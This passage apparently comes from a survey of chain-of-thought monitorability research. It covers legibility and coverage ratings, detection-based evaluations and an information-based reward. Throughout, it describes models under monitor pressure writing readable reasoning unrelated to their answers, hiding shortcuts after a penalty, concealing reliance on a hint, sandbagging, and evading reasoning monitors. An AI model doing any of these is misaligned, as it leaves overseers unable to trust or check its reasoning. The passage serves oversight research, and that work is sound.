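Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure monitorability without counting bits. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, they have a language model rate each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person could follow the reasoning, which must be in the same language as the prompt. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. They rate only chains of thought that led to correct answers on hard problems, on the grounds that the model must have done some reasoning to get there.

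The ratings were checked by damaging good chains of thought. Encoding the text or replacing words with nonsense lowered the legibility score, and deleting paragraphs lowered the coverage score. Five reasoning models from 2025 scored 97% to 100% of the maximum for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage.

These scores describe the text as judged by a reader who isn't looking for any particular misbehaviour. They don't measure information or count detections. Emmons and colleagues say the scores also don't test whether the reasoning matches the final output, or whether a model is trying to evade a monitor.

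The mathematics experiment shows how much this can matter. Anwar and colleagues applied the same ratings to their trained models, with the following results:

| Reward on mathematics | Legibility | Coverage | Monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed check | 3.97 | 2.13 | 31.9% |
| Flawed check and monitor | 3.95 | 3.27 | 6.4% |
| The same, plus information | 3.95 | 3.33 | 94.3% |

Monitor pressure raised coverage by more than a point while the monitor's accuracy fell to 6.4%. The model had learned to write full, readable mathematics that had little to do with its answer. Coverage was more useful on Lean, where it was 2.47 in the run with the information reward and below 1 in both runs without it.

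### Counting detections

The evaluations that Guan and colleagues published in 2025 count detections. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the input, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can find evidence that the change influenced the model.
- Process evaluations test whether a monitor can find a valid route to the solution when the model's answer is correct.
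- Outcome-property evaluations test whether a monitor can detect something about the output that has an independent label, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution.

Guan and colleagues also give the monitor the reasoning alone, the actions alone, or everything. Comparing actions alone with everything shows what the reasoning adds for a monitor that already has the actions. Conditional mutual information measures much the same thing for an ideal reader.

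One of their scores, g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor flags by the share of negative cases that it passes. For the coding agent in the first section, flagging every suspicious remark catches 80% of the cheats and passes 93.7% of the honest tasks, for a score of 0.75. A monitor that never flags anything scores zero, however rare cheating is, so g-mean² would have been more revealing than accuracy in the experiments above. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses g-mean² as its main measure to study how reinforcement learning affects reasoning.

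MonitorBench, a later set of tests, scores interventions differently, as *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) explains. Suppose a hint raises a model's success rate from 40% to 90%. At least 50 of every 90 successes, or 55.6%, then depend on the hint. If the monitor finds that the reasoning relies on the hint in 40% of the successes, the score is 40/55.6, or 72%. A monitor that flagged every success would get the maximum score of 100%, because false alarms aren't penalised.

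Wang and colleagues applied this score to looped models, which pass each token through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without writing more text. They told the models to conceal their use of a hint. Doubling the number of passes from four to eight lowered one small model's score on logic questions from 77.9% to 41.8%. Scores on five of the eight tasks stayed fairly stable, and looped models were no less monitorable overall than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

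Monitorability also depends on which kind of control a model has over its reasoning. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) ran six of Guan and colleagues' evaluations on twelve models. Models good at following instructions to add something to their reasoning, or to change its style, tended to be easier to monitor, while those good at leaving things out were often harder. This fits the equation experiment, in which the first strategy the model learned was to leave out steps.

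A monitor's detections can be counted only if the model misbehaves. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied these evaluations to DiffusionGemma, a text-diffusion relative of Google's Gemma models. The model never misbehaved on the one public data set for outcome properties, so the paper has no result for that type. On the other types, DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma. An information estimate can be calculated without any misbehaviour, for any model whose probabilities are available, but it doesn't show whether the information is about anything worth detecting.

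### A penalty on reasoning, and explanations that persuade weak readers

Developers could also put pressure on the reasoning without using a monitor, by penalising any open mention of a shortcut. Suppose a model takes a shortcut on 10% of tasks, never mentions one it doesn't take, and gives no other clues. Before the penalty, it leaves 10% of its shortcuts unmentioned. Afterwards, it takes just as many but leaves 40% unmentioned.

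After the penalty, the information that the reasoning carries about shortcuts falls from 0.39 bits per task to 0.23. Open mentions of shortcuts also fall, from 9% of tasks to 6%, so an overseer who counted only mentions would think that the model was improving. Calculating the bits requires labels, so someone has to find the unmentioned shortcuts by other means.

Training a model to give more reasons doesn't guarantee more information either. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of their counterfactual experiments on real conversations, described in an earlier section, to train two Qwen models. In one version, the model learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change its behaviour. This worked well, and the skill carried over to kinds of prompt not seen in training. In the other, the model learned to write a report on the causes of its behaviour,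 following each cause with the experiments that supported it.

The explanations helped none of the five predictors before training. After training, they helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse, because the models confidently described specific experiments and were often wrong about the results. The strong predictors already did well from the conversation alone, so they had more accuracy to lose by believing a false explanation.

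The smaller model's answers to questions with a planted hint, the user's own opinion about a moral dispute, show how this can happen. Before training, the model almost never reported that the opinion had influenced it. After training, it reported this in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 82% of the cases where it had not. If both kinds of case are equally common, the model's report gives less than a thousandth of a bit about whether the opinion changed the answer. An evaluation that checked only the cases where it did would have recorded a large gain in honesty.

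### Deliberate underperformance and evasion

A model could also sandbag, which means doing worse work than it can while appearing to try. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* includes a test for sandbagging, with questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

A monitor can miss sandbagging for lack of information, because the model's text leaves out the real reason for a failure, or through an error of judgement, because the monitor believes an obstacle the model made up. These two problems need different remedies.

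In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models, OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors in adversarial tests when instructed to. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI researchers have described Astra as substantially less monitorable than earlier models. OpenAI saw no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. A model that can solve a task without writing much down has less need to disguise its reasoning, and OpenAI suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

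### Can one measure be both target and test?

The case for training on information is strongest when the alternative is training against a monitor. A model can avoid a penalty for suspicious reasoning by writing reasoning that looks less suspicious, and this happened in the runs trained against a monitor. An information reward instead favours reasoning that predicts the output, so the model loses reward if it leaves that reasoning out. Neither rewarding nor penalizing the reasoning avoids the penalty's side effects, but when the check was flawed, the reasoning did not stay monitorable on mathematics or Lean.

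Once developers train on an estimate, however, a high value is weak evidence that a monitor will do well. Training reinforces anything that raises the estimate, including copied answers, harmless details and text that only the model can decode. After Anwar and colleagues added the information reward on code, the correlation between the estimate and monitor accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.19, although the reward still helped improve the model's behaviour.

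If the estimate switches to the monitor's probabilities, private codes no longer raise the score, but the target model can raise it by persuading the monitor. A weak reader would have given a good score to the trained explanations that misled stronger predictors. A stronger reader is harder to mislead, but it may also pick up information that the deployed monitor misses.

Training that rewards a model for how well a reader predicts it may also generalise poorly. Karvonen and colleagues cite *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, where such training gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions.

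Developers who have reliable labels for even part of a task can reward correct verdicts directly, which did at least as well as the information reward on every task here. Without labels, the information reward is a reasonable substitute as long as the final test is separate from it. That test should use a monitor that played no part in training and known cases of misbehaviour, and report both the share caught and the share of false alarms. Anwar and colleagues repeated their coding and mathematics experiments with a Llama monitor and found broadly similar benefits, but they had trained the target models against that monitor too.

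Even this test doesn't cover behaviour that can't be labelled case by case. If a model fails at a hard research task, nobody can tell from the failure alone whether it tried. Deliberate underperformance might show up only as a difference in results between two sets of matched tasks, such as the same problems presented with different purposes. A test of monitors for this behaviour would then have to start from such pairs.
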